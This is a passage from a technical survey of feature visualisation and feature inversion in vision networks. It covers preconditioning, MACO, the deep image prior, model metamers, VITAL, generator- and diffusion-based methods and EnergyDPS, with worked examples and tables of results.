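Suppose $x$ has two components, and $S$ multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 0.1. The scaling applies once in the gradient and again in the conversion back to $x$, so $SS^T$ multiplies the two components of the gradient by 1 and 0.01. If the gradient is (1, 1), the first component of $x$ moves a hundred times as far as the second.

The optima stay where they were, because every $x$ corresponds to exactly one $z$ with the same activation, and $S^T g$ is zero only where $g$ is zero. Suppose the activation is highest at (1, 1) and falls by half the squared distance from that point, and the search starts at (0, 0) with η = 0.1. After 50 steps, the first component is at 0.995 and the second only at 0.05. The second takes 5,000 steps to reach 0.99. Stopping at 50 steps therefore gives a very different image from stopping at 5,000, even though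 both searches are heading for the same point. In a deep network with many local maxima, the path can also determine which maximum the search reaches.

Fourier parameterisation applies this to frequencies. The Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of waves. The search updates a list $z$ of wave coefficients, and the image is

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(w \odot z),$$

where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse transform and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The scales $w$ are large for low frequencies and small for high ones, to match the typical strength of each wave in photographs. High-frequency patterns can still form, but they need a gradient that pushes for them consistently.

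This depends on the scales. Without them, a suitably normalised Fourier transform only rotates the coordinates, so $SS^T$ is the identity and plain gradient ascent takes the same steps as in pixels. Zhu and Cangelosi credit the frequency domain with suppressing high-frequency noise, but their formula, $x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)$, contains no scales, so it would not suppress that noise under plain gradient ascent. The effect also depends on the optimiser. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately. Both components of $z$ in the earlier example would then move about equally far, and the difference in $x$ would be about tenfold.

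A pixel that is bright in red is usually bright in green and blue too. *Feature Visualization* measures these correlations in the training images and splits the covariance matrix $C$ into $LL^T$ (a Cholesky decomposition). The search then works on new colour coordinates $u$, with $x = Lu$, so each step changes the colours by $\eta C g$. Suppose two channels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A gradient of (1, 1), which brightens both, becomes (1.9, 1.9). A gradient of (1, −1), which brightens one and darkens the other, becomes (0.1, −0.1). Brightness therefore changes 19 times as fast as the contrast between the two colours, which discourages the garish colours that are rare in photographs.

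It is unclear whether preconditioning also acts as a regulariser. Ordinary ascent keeps improving images slowly with further steps, so it might reach the same result if it ran long enough. However, *Feature Visualization* reports that preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns when all other regularisers are off. Images looked better and developed faster with preconditioning, and looked better still with random transformations added, although the settings for ascent with and without preconditioning are hard to match fairly.

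Fort and Whitaker use coordinates of a different kind. They build an image from components $P_r$ at many resolutions, from a single pixel to 224 × 224:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_r \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big).$$

The image is built by adding components at different resolutions, and a rescaled tanh function keeps its pixel values between 0 and 1. The finest component alone could produce almost any image, but a smooth change can build up in many components at once, so it grows faster than fine detail. The image was optimised to match the CLIP vector of a caption. In a side-by-side example, optimising pixels directly gave noise, and adding random shifts, pixel noise and two more CLIP models gave some structure. Only the version with all the resolutions gave a coherent picture, after 100 steps. Some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason.

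Fort and Whitaker also had to penalise similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition", because images optimised with CLIP otherwise tended to contain the caption as written text. The penalty makes sense for producing attractive pictures, but in feature visualisation it would hide the fact that written words activate the target.

### MACO: fixed magnitudes, free phases

Preconditioning slows the growth of high frequencies but doesn't prevent it. Fel and colleagues made Fourier-parameterised images for all the ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, and found that the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. They saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG. The standard vision transformer has no pooling layers and its patches don't overlap, whereas VGG does have pooling, so pooling and overlapping strides can't be the whole explanation of the noise.

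Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), takes away the freedom to add energy at high frequencies. Each wave in an image has a magnitude $r$, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural images such as those in ImageNet, starts from random phases and optimises only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big) \Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|.$$

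Here $D$ is the collection of photographs. Shifting the waves is enough to draw objects, because an edge forms where many waves rise together. Fel and colleagues fixed the magnitudes because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Unlike preconditioning, MACO restricts which images are possible, so it cannot produce an image with unusual magnitudes even if that image would activate the unit more.

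MACO has no penalty weight to tune and uses only two transformations, added noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. It also adds up the size of each pixel's gradient over all steps and makes pixels with small totals transparent to hide areas that mattered little to the search.

In 2023, Fel and colleagues compared MACO with two other methods, Fourier parameterisation and direct optimisation of pixels, each of which used ten transformations. For each network, they compared images generated for 500 class logits. The plausibility score measures how far an image's internal activations lie from those of real images of its class. FID compares the whole set of generated images with a set of photographs, using activations from a separate network. Lower scores are better on both measures.

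| Score | Network | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | FlexiViT | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
| Plausibility | ViT | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| Plausibility | ResNetV2 | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| FID | FlexiViT | 230.7 | 250.3 | 247.1 |
| FID | ViT | 241.7 | 257.8 | 268.6 |
| FID | ResNetV2 | 312.7 | 318.2 | 346.4 |

They also gave the images to six other classifiers, which recognised the intended class in 48% to 97% of MACO's images, depending on the pair of networks, and in 20% to 64% of the Fourier images. All three measures favour images that resemble natural ones, and MACO builds in part of that resemblance through the magnitudes. As Fel and colleagues acknowledge, a realistic image doesn't necessarily explain the network, and an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal a spurious feature. Realism and activation conflicted in a separate test on FlexiViT.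 As they removed MACO's transparency, crops and noise one after another, the logit rose from 5.12 to 11.7 and the plausibility score worsened from 572 to 707.

Their September 2023 study had 174 participants and covered output units of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Participants saw visualisations of a unit and two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Those who saw MACO images, with or without transparency, were correct significantly more often than those who saw Fourier images. The Fourier group did not differ significantly from a control group that saw no visualisations. The vision transformer was significantly harder to predict than the other two networks.

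### An untrained network as the source of the image

The constraint can also come from a second network that produces the image. *Deep Image Prior* (2017) uses a convolutional network $f_\theta$ with random initial parameters θ and no training on any dataset. The network receives a random input $z$ and outputs an image. The researcher keeps $z$ fixed and optimises θ until the image meets the target. For activation maximisation, this means

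$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; a(f_\theta(z)), \qquad x^* = f_{\theta^*}(z),$$

with the weights of the network under study still fixed.

A network with enough parameters could produce any image, including noise. The constraint comes from the architecture, which combines filtering with upsampling (enlarging a small grid of values) and tends to produce smooth images first. This is mathematically similar to preconditioning. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the parameters, a small step changes the image by about $\eta JJ^T g$. Here $JJ^T$ takes the place of $SS^T$, but it changes during the search. Changing one parameter alters pixels across a whole area.

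The main evidence for this prior comes from image restoration, where the target is a damaged photograph. In the results that *DeepRED* (2019) summarises, the deep image prior was substantially better than total variation at increasing an image's resolution, but worse than networks trained for the task. It was slightly worse than a leading conventional method at removing noise. These results are good evidence that the architecture favours natural images, but they don't test whether the resulting image represents a unit faithfully.

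The method is slow because it optimises an entire network for each image. It can also overfit: if the network is fitted to a noisy photograph for too long, it eventually reproduces the noise. The usual remedy is to stop early. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) instead adds random noise to the gradient steps and samples many parameter settings rather than relying on one. Similarly, in activation maximisation, a long search can still find parameters that produce high-frequency patterns.

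### Failures on large networks

More recent tests are less favourable to MACO than the 2023 results. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) generated three images per ImageNet class with five networks, then measured how often each network assigned its own images to the intended class, and how often CLIP did.

| Network | Own network: MACO | Own network: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: photographs |
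|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4% | 21.3% | 12.9% | 6.7% | 69.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base | 66.1% | 60.1% | 7.2% | 2.8% | 65.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 9.2% | 15.5% | 9.3% | 4.9% | 70.6% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3% | 25.3% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 64.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 10.3% | 65.8% |

Other logits can rise further than the target's, as with the hartebeest and the impala. For one MACO image of a Maltese dog, ResNet50's top two classes were "silky terrier", at 41%, and "coral reef", at 20%. The silky terrier is a similar-looking dog, but the coral reef score suggests that the image contained patterns unrelated to dogs.

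Several differences complicate the comparison with the 2023 scores. Fel and colleagues tested other networks and used 512 × 512 images, while the table gives scores for 224 × 224 images. Resolution clearly matters, since Görgün and colleagues found MACO's images easier to read at 1,024 × 1,024, yet ResNet50's accuracy on them fell to 2.1%. They also gave the Fourier method MACO's two transformations instead of its usual, longer list, so the Fourier method's scores may be lower than it can achieve. They were also promoting a rival method, which matches the activations of real photographs and scored between 89.6% and almost 100% on the networks' own classifications.

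Inner neurons were difficult too. For 90 neurons in ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues compared the optimised images with the 50 photographs that activated each neuron most. They measured how well activation separated the two sets, where 1 means that every optimised image activates the neuron more than every photograph and 0.5 means no difference. MACO scored 0.26 and Fourier parameterisation 0.31, so the optimised images usually activated the neuron less than the photographs did. Constraints this strong can prevent the search from finding images that activate the neuron highly.

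*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that activation maximisation with MACO often left high-frequency artefacts in images for sparse features of the vision model DINOv3. In the paper's evaluation, four human raters gave MACO's images an average interpretability score of 1.92 out of 4, compared with 2.92 for the paper's own method, which relies on a diffusion model. MACO can still produce artefacts because it fixes how much high-frequency energy the image contains but not where that energy goes, so the phases can concentrate it in patterns that excite the unit.

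## Reconstructing an input from its activations

Activation maximisation pushes one number as high as the constraints allow. Feature inversion starts from a real image instead. The researcher records every activation that an image $x_0$ produces at a chosen layer, puts the image aside, and searches for an input that produces the same activations:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(x_0) \rVert^2 + \lambda R(x).$$

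The activations $f(x)$ are called the code of $x$. Reconstruction uses the same loop as activation maximisation, except that each step reduces the distance between the code of the current input and the code of the original image. The search has a natural end because the distance cannot fall below zero, and the result helps to show how much of the original image the code preserves.

### What each layer keeps

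Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, inverted a close copy of AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They counted each convolution, ReLU, pooling and normalisation step as a layer, for a total of 20. Every search started from noise and used two penalties. One was the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, which grows steeply for extreme values, keeping pixels within a normal range. The other was total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. They first tried summing the sizes of these differences, but this left isolated spikes at the pixels that pooling had sampled. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

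They reconstructed 100 photographs from each layer. The errors below measure the distance between the reconstruction's code and the original's, as a percentage of the average distance between the codes of two different photographs.

| Layer | Error | Typical reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | Almost the original photograph |
| Third convolution | 14.4% | The photograph, somewhat fuzzy |
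| Fifth convolution | 25.7% | The photograph, fuzzier still |
| First fully connected layer | 18.6% | Parts similar but not identical to the original's |
| Second fully connected layer, after ReLU | 15.5% | Several copies of the object at different positions and scales |
| Class scores | 8.5% | A rough sketch with some recognisable parts |

The errors do not form a clear trend because Mahendran and Vedaldi made the total-variation penalty ten times stronger for the middle layers and a hundred times stronger for the last ones. With the weakest penalty, the error for the fifth convolution was only 12.6%. They chose the stronger penalty because it gave more interpretable pictures.

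Reconstructions from the class scores have the lowest error, although they look the least like the original photographs. The error compares codes, so it can be small even when the pictures differ greatly. By the last layers, the code no longer determines where an object is, how large it is or how many copies there are, and fine detail is gone. Some visual information remains even in the deepest layers, where reconstructions of an abstract pattern that belongs to no ImageNet class still showed its distinctive features.

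The same search can also be run on just part of a layer. AlexNet's early layers consist of two groups of channels that do not exchange information. Reconstructions from one group contained mainly broad areas of colour, and those from the other mainly fine differences in brightness, although nobody had designed the groups to differ in this way. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed images from a central block of 5 × 5 positions. In some layers, this block determined a much smaller part of the image than its filters could in principle cover.

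### Many images with the same code

Suppose a layer keeps only the sum of two pixels, $x_1 + x_2$, and the original image is (0.9, 0.1). The layer outputs 1 for this image, as it does for (0.5, 0.5), (0, 1) and every other pair that sums to 1. The gradient of $(x_1 + x_2 - 1)^2$ is the same for both pixels, so a search without a penalty changes them by equal amounts and preserves the difference between them in the starting image. From (0.2, 0) it ends at (0.6, 0.4), and from (0, 0.6) it ends at (0.2, 0.8).

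Adding the penalty $\lambda(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ makes the answer unique, with both pixels equal to $1/(2+\lambda)$. Both pixels approach 0.5 as λ approaches zero. With λ = 0.1, they are about 0.476 and sum to 0.95, so the penalty also makes the match slightly worse. Their equal brightness comes from the penalty, not the code. A weak penalty on the distance from (0.8, 0) would have selected (0.9, 0.1), which happens to be the original.

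Real networks discard far more. AlexNet turns 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 pixel values into 1,000 class scores, so any image can be changed very slightly in at least 153,587 independent directions with practically no effect on the scores. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the penalty, the search still closely matched the codes of deep layers, but the images hardly resembled anything natural.

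A classifier has to discard some differences between images, such as lighting or the position of an object. Images that produce the same activations in a layer show which differences that layer discards, and researchers can then check whether people ignore them too.

### Model metamers

Physically different mixtures of light that look exactly the same colour are called metamers. Researchers have long used them to find out what human vision discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied the idea to artificial networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at one stage of a network. All later stages, including the final classification, then match as well because they receive the same information.

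Feather and colleagues generated each metamer by running the search for 24,000 steps from random noise. They used no regulariser, because one would have hidden differences between the network and people. They accepted a metamer only if the network assigned it to the same class as the original and its activations matched the original's better than chance on three measures. They estimated chance from a million random pairs of training examples.

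They made metamers of 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear", "chair" and "truck". Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people had classified 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did about as well or better. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph, so nobody could recognise a metamer from having seen its original.

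The first experiment had 22 participants and covered five standard ImageNet networks, and the second had 21 participants and covered five networks trained on larger datasets. For most networks, people could fully recognise metamers from the early stages, which closely resembled the original photographs. Recognition fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the latest stages, where many metamers looked like noise. The networks still classified these metamers as well as the photographs. The result was the same for two speech-recognition networks, where participants picked the spoken word from 793 possibilities.

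Training with labels is not the cause, because networks trained without them produced equally unrecognisable metamers at their final stages. Image classifiers' known bias towards texture over shape, which people do not share, is not the cause either. Training on images with altered textures reduces this bias, but it did not change how recognisable the metamers were.

Mahendran and Vedaldi found recognisable parts even in reconstructions from AlexNet's last layers. To test how much the regulariser might contribute to this, Feather and colleagues added the same two penalties to their search on AlexNet. The penalties made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised them much less often than photographs. The penalties also made the activations harder to match. With the strongest total-variation penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers passed the checks at the first ReLU stage. The penalty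 therefore makes some of a regularised reconstruction recognisable, so a recognisable picture is weak evidence that the layer represents the object as a person would.

Changing the network helped more than changing the search. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial changes, made the metamers more recognisable in every vision network tested. Training on random changes of the same size did not. Yet among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to adversarial changes did not significantly predict how recognisable their metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). Smoothing AlexNet's activations before each step that shrinks the image also helped, mainly at the intermediate stages. Such steps contribute to checkerboard noise in feature visualisation.

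Other networks mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers too. Across more than 200 network stages, the metamers that people found hard to recognise were also the ones other networks got wrong. Much of what a network ignores therefore seems to be peculiar to that network rather than a requirement of the task. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tried to remove these peculiarities by matching the activations of several networks at once. About 25 other networks then recognised, on average, 48% of early-stage metamers, 55% of middle-stage ones and 42% of late-stage ones. The late-stage figure was higher than in most earlier experiments, where it had been below 20%, but the early-stage figure was rather low.

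Human perception might have peculiarities of its own, but they can't be found by computing gradients through a brain. *MAME* (2025) instead moves an image away from a reference along directions in a network's activation space and uses people's responses to estimate how far it can go before they notice. The results suggest that early layers, summarised by Gram matrices, are less well aligned with human perception than later ones. This doesn't contradict the finding that late-stage metamers are the least recognisable, because *MAME* looks for changes in activations that people don't notice, whereas Feather and colleagues looked for noticeable changes to an image that leave the matched activations nearly the same.

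A network that fails the metamer test can't be a full account of human recognition, but a network that passes isn't necessarily one. Feather and colleagues point out that a network that copied its input would pass, because its only metamer would be the original input. The search may also find some kinds of metamer more easily than others, which could distort comparisons between networks.

### Following the original computation backwards

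In *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) objects to the usual search because, if thousands of different images fit the same code, it is hard to see how any one of them could show what a layer took from a particular photograph. Shu also points out that the search computes its gradients at the image it is currently changing, so the way the network processed the original photograph plays no direct part.

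Shu's alternative keeps a record of that processing. Let $h$ be the activations at one layer and $u$ those at the next, and let $J$ be the table of derivatives of $u$ with respect to $h$, computed at the original photograph. Backpropagation multiplies a signal by $J^T$ to pass it back one layer. The result measures sensitivity and is not an estimate of $h$, so the method corrects it in two steps:

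$$\hat h = G\,\frac{J^T u}{C}, \qquad \tilde h = \hat h + D\, J^T (u - J\hat h).$$

$C$ is the number of channels in $u$. The matrix $G$ converts the backpropagated signal into a first estimate of $h$. Multiplying this estimate by $J$ predicts the next layer's activations, and the matrix $D$ uses the error in that prediction to improve the estimate. Both matrices come from a form of linear regression on a calibration set, typically 4,096 images. The method then treats $\tilde h$ as the known activations and repeats the procedure one layer further back until it reaches the pixels, without needing a search for each new photograph.

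The layer that computes $x_1 + x_2$ has the same derivatives, (1, 1), for every image, so they add no information to the code. The regression can at best divide the sum between the pixels as in a typical calibration image. In a layer that keeps the larger of two pixels, the derivatives depend on the image. For the image (0.9, 0.1), the code is 0.9 and the derivatives are (1, 0). Backpropagating the code gives (0.9, 0), which correctly places the brighter pixel on the left. This information comes from the derivatives, and so from the original image, because (0.1, 0.9) has the same code.

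Shu compared the two approaches on 16 photographs, using a ResNet18 network. An ordinary search with 2,000 steps matched the target activations well, with a cosine similarity of 0.958 (1 means identical direction). But its images barely resembled the original photographs (0.035), or each other when the search started from different noise (0.101). The new method's images had a similarity of 0.939 to the originals and took 0.14 seconds each instead of 24, not counting calibration.

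The low figures support Shu's objection to ordinary searches. The resemblance behind the high figure may come from the derivatives, so it doesn't show that the new method reveals what the layer extracted. Shu acknowledges that the two methods use different information and that similarity to the original doesn't measure correctness. A further experiment separates the two sources by combining the activations of one photograph with the derivatives of another. For ResNet18, the similarities were as follows.

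| Activations from | Derivatives from | Similarity to photograph A | Similarity to photograph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.034 | 0.939 |
| B | A | 0.939 | 0.032 |

The result looks like whichever photograph supplied the derivatives. Replacing the activations with those of a different photograph barely changed this resemblance, even though the method is supposed to explain the activations. The results were similar for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, but its activations had more influence.

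Shu concludes that the feature and the original computation jointly determine the result. In one of several controls, setting the activations to zero gives a blank result, which Shu takes as evidence that the method doesn't simply copy the photograph. But with the derivatives fixed, every step of the method is linear and has no constant term, so zero activations would give a blank result even if the derivatives determined almost all of the picture. A better control keeps the photograph and changes the channel. The images for different channels had an average similarity of 0.497 in ResNet18 and 0.230 in the transformer, so the choice of channel affects the picture.

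Shu also tested whether the features affected the network's predictions. The method produced pictures for groups of channels that seemed to support the network's prediction, and Shu separately replaced those channels' activations with their average values. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, this reduced the network's preference for its prediction more than replacing random channels did. The experiment shows that the channels matter, but it doesn't test whether the pictures are accurate, because it never uses them.

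Shu's method may still be useful for comparing channels within one photograph. For a whole layer, at least in ResNet18, its pictures mostly show the photograph that the network was processing. An ordinary search at least returns an image that anyone can feed back into the network to check whether the activations match.

### Matching the activations of many photographs

Matching activations can also replace maximising a unit's activation. VITAL, the rival to MACO that Görgün and colleagues proposed in 2025, optimises an image so that its activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of a set of reference photographs. For a class, the references are random photographs of that class. For an inner neuron, they are the patches of training photographs that activate its channel most strongly on average.

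For one channel with $D$ positions, let $a_{(1)} \le \dots \le a_{(D)}$ be the generated image's activations in order of size, and let $r_{(i)}$ be the average of the $i$-th smallest activation over the reference images. The loss is

$$L = \sum_{\text{layers, channels}} \frac{1}{D} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \left( a_{(i)} - r_{(i)} \right)^2 + \alpha_{TV} R_{TV}(x) + \alpha_2 \lVert x \rVert_2,$$

with total variation and the length of the image as mild extra penalties. Suppose a channel has four positions and two reference images give the activations (0, 0, 4, 0) and (2, 0, 0, 2). Sorted, these are (0, 0, 0, 4) and (0, 0, 2, 2), with the average (0, 0, 1, 3). An image with activations (3, 0, 1, 0) has a loss of zero for this channel. An image that repeats the same pattern everywhere, with activations (3, 3, 3, 3), has a loss of 5.5, though it would be an excellent result for activation maximisation.

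The loss therefore discourages the repeated motifs that are common in MACO's images, unless the photographs also contain repeated motifs, such as zebra stripes. Sorting also discards the positions of the activations, so (0, 1, 0, 3) would have a loss of zero as well. This may be one reason why VITAL has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements, a weakness that Görgün and colleagues found in all the methods they compared.

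Matching everything in the photographs would also reproduce features irrelevant to the unit. If a neuron responds to animals' ears and most of the animals are standing on grass, channels that respond to grass will be active in the reference patches. For inner neurons, Görgün and colleagues therefore multiply each activation by a relevance score before sorting. They compute the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that passes a unit's activation backwards through the network and divides it among the earlier activations that contributed. In a ResNet50 example, an ear channel and a background channel were both active, but only the ear channel had high relevance for an ear neuron. With this weighting, the picture depends on the attribution method being right.

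VITAL's class images did well in the tests where MACO's did badly. The table gives the share of images that CLIP assigned to the intended class and the FID score (lower is better). FID scores are comparable only within a row.

| Network | CLIP: VITAL | CLIP: photographs | FID: VITAL | FID: MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 66.6% | 69.1% | 58.8 | 360.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base | 63.5% | 65.7% | 3.9 | 62.6 |
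| DenseNet121 | 58.7% | 70.6% | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| ViT-L-16 | 68.2% | 64.8% | 126.3 | 947.0 |
| ViT-L-32 | 56.0% | 65.8% | 147.3 | 2318.9 |

VITAL optimises something close to what FID measures, as Görgün and colleagues acknowledge, so CLIP provides a more independent test. They also tested DeepInversion, which raises the class score while matching statistics of the network's features. ResNet50 and DenseNet121 assigned all the images generated from them to the intended class, but CLIP did so for only 30% of the ResNet50 images and 10% of the DenseNet121 images. As with metamers, one network may not recognise an image generated from another.

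The human study had 58 participants and three tasks. In the first, participants rated from 1 to 5 how well an image showed a named class. In the second, they rated how well an image for an inner neuron matched photographs that activate that neuron strongly. In both tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many ratings of 4 or 5 as the other methods. In the third, participants described a class image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than that of the other methods, and even its weaker images scored close to 0.5, compared with about 0.25 for the others.

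The third task is the most convincing evidence that people can recognise the images, since participants had no hint of the answer. The second favours VITAL because it tests resemblance to the kind of photographs that VITAL imitates. None of the three tasks measures whether an image helps people predict what the network will do. Görgün and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice test modelled on Fel and colleagues' study, and VITAL did best there too.

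The reference photographs make the images recognisable, but they also change what the images are evidence of. For a class, the main version of the loss doesn't include the class score, so if every photograph of a dumbbell includes an arm, VITAL will tend to draw an arm whether or not arms raise the "dumbbell" score. The arms in the 2015 images were informative because that search started from noise and had no dumbbell photographs to copy. For inner neurons, the loss takes the unit into account through relevance scores, but the images still don't distinguish causes of the activation from correlates as directly as images made by maximising it.

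One of VITAL's examples has this problem. Görgün and colleagues visualised the channels most relevant to ResNet50's "pineapple" class, and the pictures suggested that these channels respond to groups of fruit. They read this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. But the other fruit in the pictures could have come from the reference patches. Erasing the other fruit from real photographs and measuring the change in the "pineapple" score would show whether the network depends on it.

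## Using generative models to keep images natural

VITAL makes its images natural by imitating photographs that a researcher selects for each unit. A single generative model can provide a similar constraint for all units. After training on a large collection of photographs, the model produces new images that resemble them, and researchers can restrict the search to images it can produce. The results look much more like photographs than those of earlier methods. However, the model also adds objects, backgrounds and colours that were common in its training data, which makes it harder to tell what in the picture the unit responds to.

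### Optimising the input of a generator

A generator is a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into an image. The researcher fixes the weights of both the generator and the network under study, and searches for the code whose image activates the unit most:

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \big[\, a(G(z)) - \lambda R(z) \,\big], \qquad x^* = G(z^*).$$

Backpropagation first computes the gradient $g$ of the activation with respect to the image, then continues through the generator to the code. The gradient with respect to the code is $J^T g$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the pixels with respect to the code. The deep image prior instead keeps the code fixed and optimises the weights of an untrained generator.

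As a simple example of the risk, suppose a generator takes one number *z* between 0 and 1 and gives both pixels of an image that brightness, so $G(z) = (z, z)$. The unit is max(0, 2*x*₁ − 3*x*₂ + 1) from the background section. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the best image for this unit is (1, 0), which has an activation of 3, but the generator can't produce it. For the images it can produce, the activation is 1 − *z*, so the search ends at the black image (0, 0) with an activation of 1. The unit would seem to respond to darkness, although it responds most strongly when the first pixel is bright and the second is dark.

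Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced this kind of search in 2016, and the later survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes how they trained the generator. CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, converts an image into 4,096 activations at its first fully connected layer. The generator learned to turn those activations back into the image, which amounts to feature inversion without a search. As in a generative adversarial network (GAN), a second network learned to distinguish generated images from real ones, and training rewarded the generator for images that the second network classified as real. To keep the codes within a normal range, the researchers clipped them and added a small L2 penalty.

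The survey compares the results with those of hand-designed penalties. An image optimised for "bell pepper" with such penalties often contains several scattered fragments of pepper, so it is unclear whether CaffeNet had learned the shape of a whole pepper or only local patterns such as shiny green skin. The generator's images have more natural colours and more coherent objects. But they don't show which of these CaffeNet had learned, because a generator trained on photographs will tend to draw a whole pepper even for a unit that responds only to the skin. Cutting the pepper in the image into pieces, shuffling them and measuring the activation again would be a better test.

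The images also lacked variety, and resembled the nine validation photographs that activated the unit most. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* addressed this by adding noise to the search. For a class $c$ with probability $P_c$, the update is

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \varepsilon_1 \frac{\partial \log P_c(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \varepsilon_2 \frac{\partial \log p(x_t)}{\partial x_t} + \text{noise},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of natural images. The step of size ε₁ raises the probability of the class, and the step of size ε₂ makes the image more typical. The noise keeps different runs from ending at the same picture. Nobody can write down $p(x)$, but a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise, can estimate the second gradient because it moves a noisy input towards more typical ones. In practice, the researchers applied this learned prior to the generator's code instead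 of the pixels.

Without the noise, the update is activation maximisation with $\log p(x)$ as a learned regulariser. If the noise has the right strength and the steps are small, the images become approximate random samples from a distribution proportional to $p(x)P_c(x)$, which favours images that are both natural and confidently classified. Researchers can set ε₁ and ε₂ separately to control how much the prior influences the image, and no setting is correct for every unit.

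### Searching for a prompt

Later methods use diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. A text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion also takes a prompt, which it converts into vectors that influence every step. Two methods published in 2025, DiffExplainer by Pennisi and colleagues and DEXTER by Carnemolla and colleagues, search for a prompt that makes the model produce activating images. Zhou and colleagues write the search as

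$$c^* = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)} \big[\, s(x) \,\big],$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation. The target is an average because the same prompt gives a different image for each sample of starting noise.

DiffExplainer can optimise the prompt's vectors directly by backpropagating through the diffusion process, and the resulting vectors need not correspond to any words. DEXTER searches for actual words, which people can read, but it has far fewer prompts to choose from. Both methods can work well for a classifier's outputs, since a class's name is often a good prompt for it. But an internal feature might respond to a texture or a curve that no short phrase describes. The images can also be hard to interpret. If the best prompt for a feature that responds to stripes includes the idea of a zebra, the model will draw the rest of the zebra and probably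 some grass.

### EnergyDPS: reweighting natural images

Zhou and colleagues proposed EnergyDPS in May 2026 as a way to use a diffusion model without prompts. They look for a whole distribution of images, $q$, instead of one best image. Its average activation must reach a chosen level $m$, and otherwise it should differ as little as possible from the distribution of natural images, $p$. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which is the average of $\log q(x) - \log p(x)$ over images drawn from $q$. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. The distribution that meets the requirement with the smallest divergence is

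$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[ e^{\beta s(x)} \big].$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each image by a factor that grows with its activation, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The constant β depends on $m$, since a higher target requires stronger reweighting.

Suppose there are only three kinds of image. Landscapes make up 90% of them and have an activation of 0, empty tennis courts make up 9% and have an activation of 1, and close-ups of tennis balls make up 1% and have an activation of 5. With β = 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 148.4. Multiplying each factor by its original probability gives 0.90, 0.245 and 1.484, and dividing these by their total of 2.629 gives the new probabilities.

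| β | Landscapes | Empty courts | Tennis balls | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.993 | 5.0 |

Activation maximisation would produce only tennis balls, so the images wouldn't show that the unit also responds weakly to tennis courts. Reweighting with β = 1 keeps the courts, but it also keeps many landscapes, which don't activate the unit at all. A viewer would have to measure the unit's activation on each image to find out which ones activate it.

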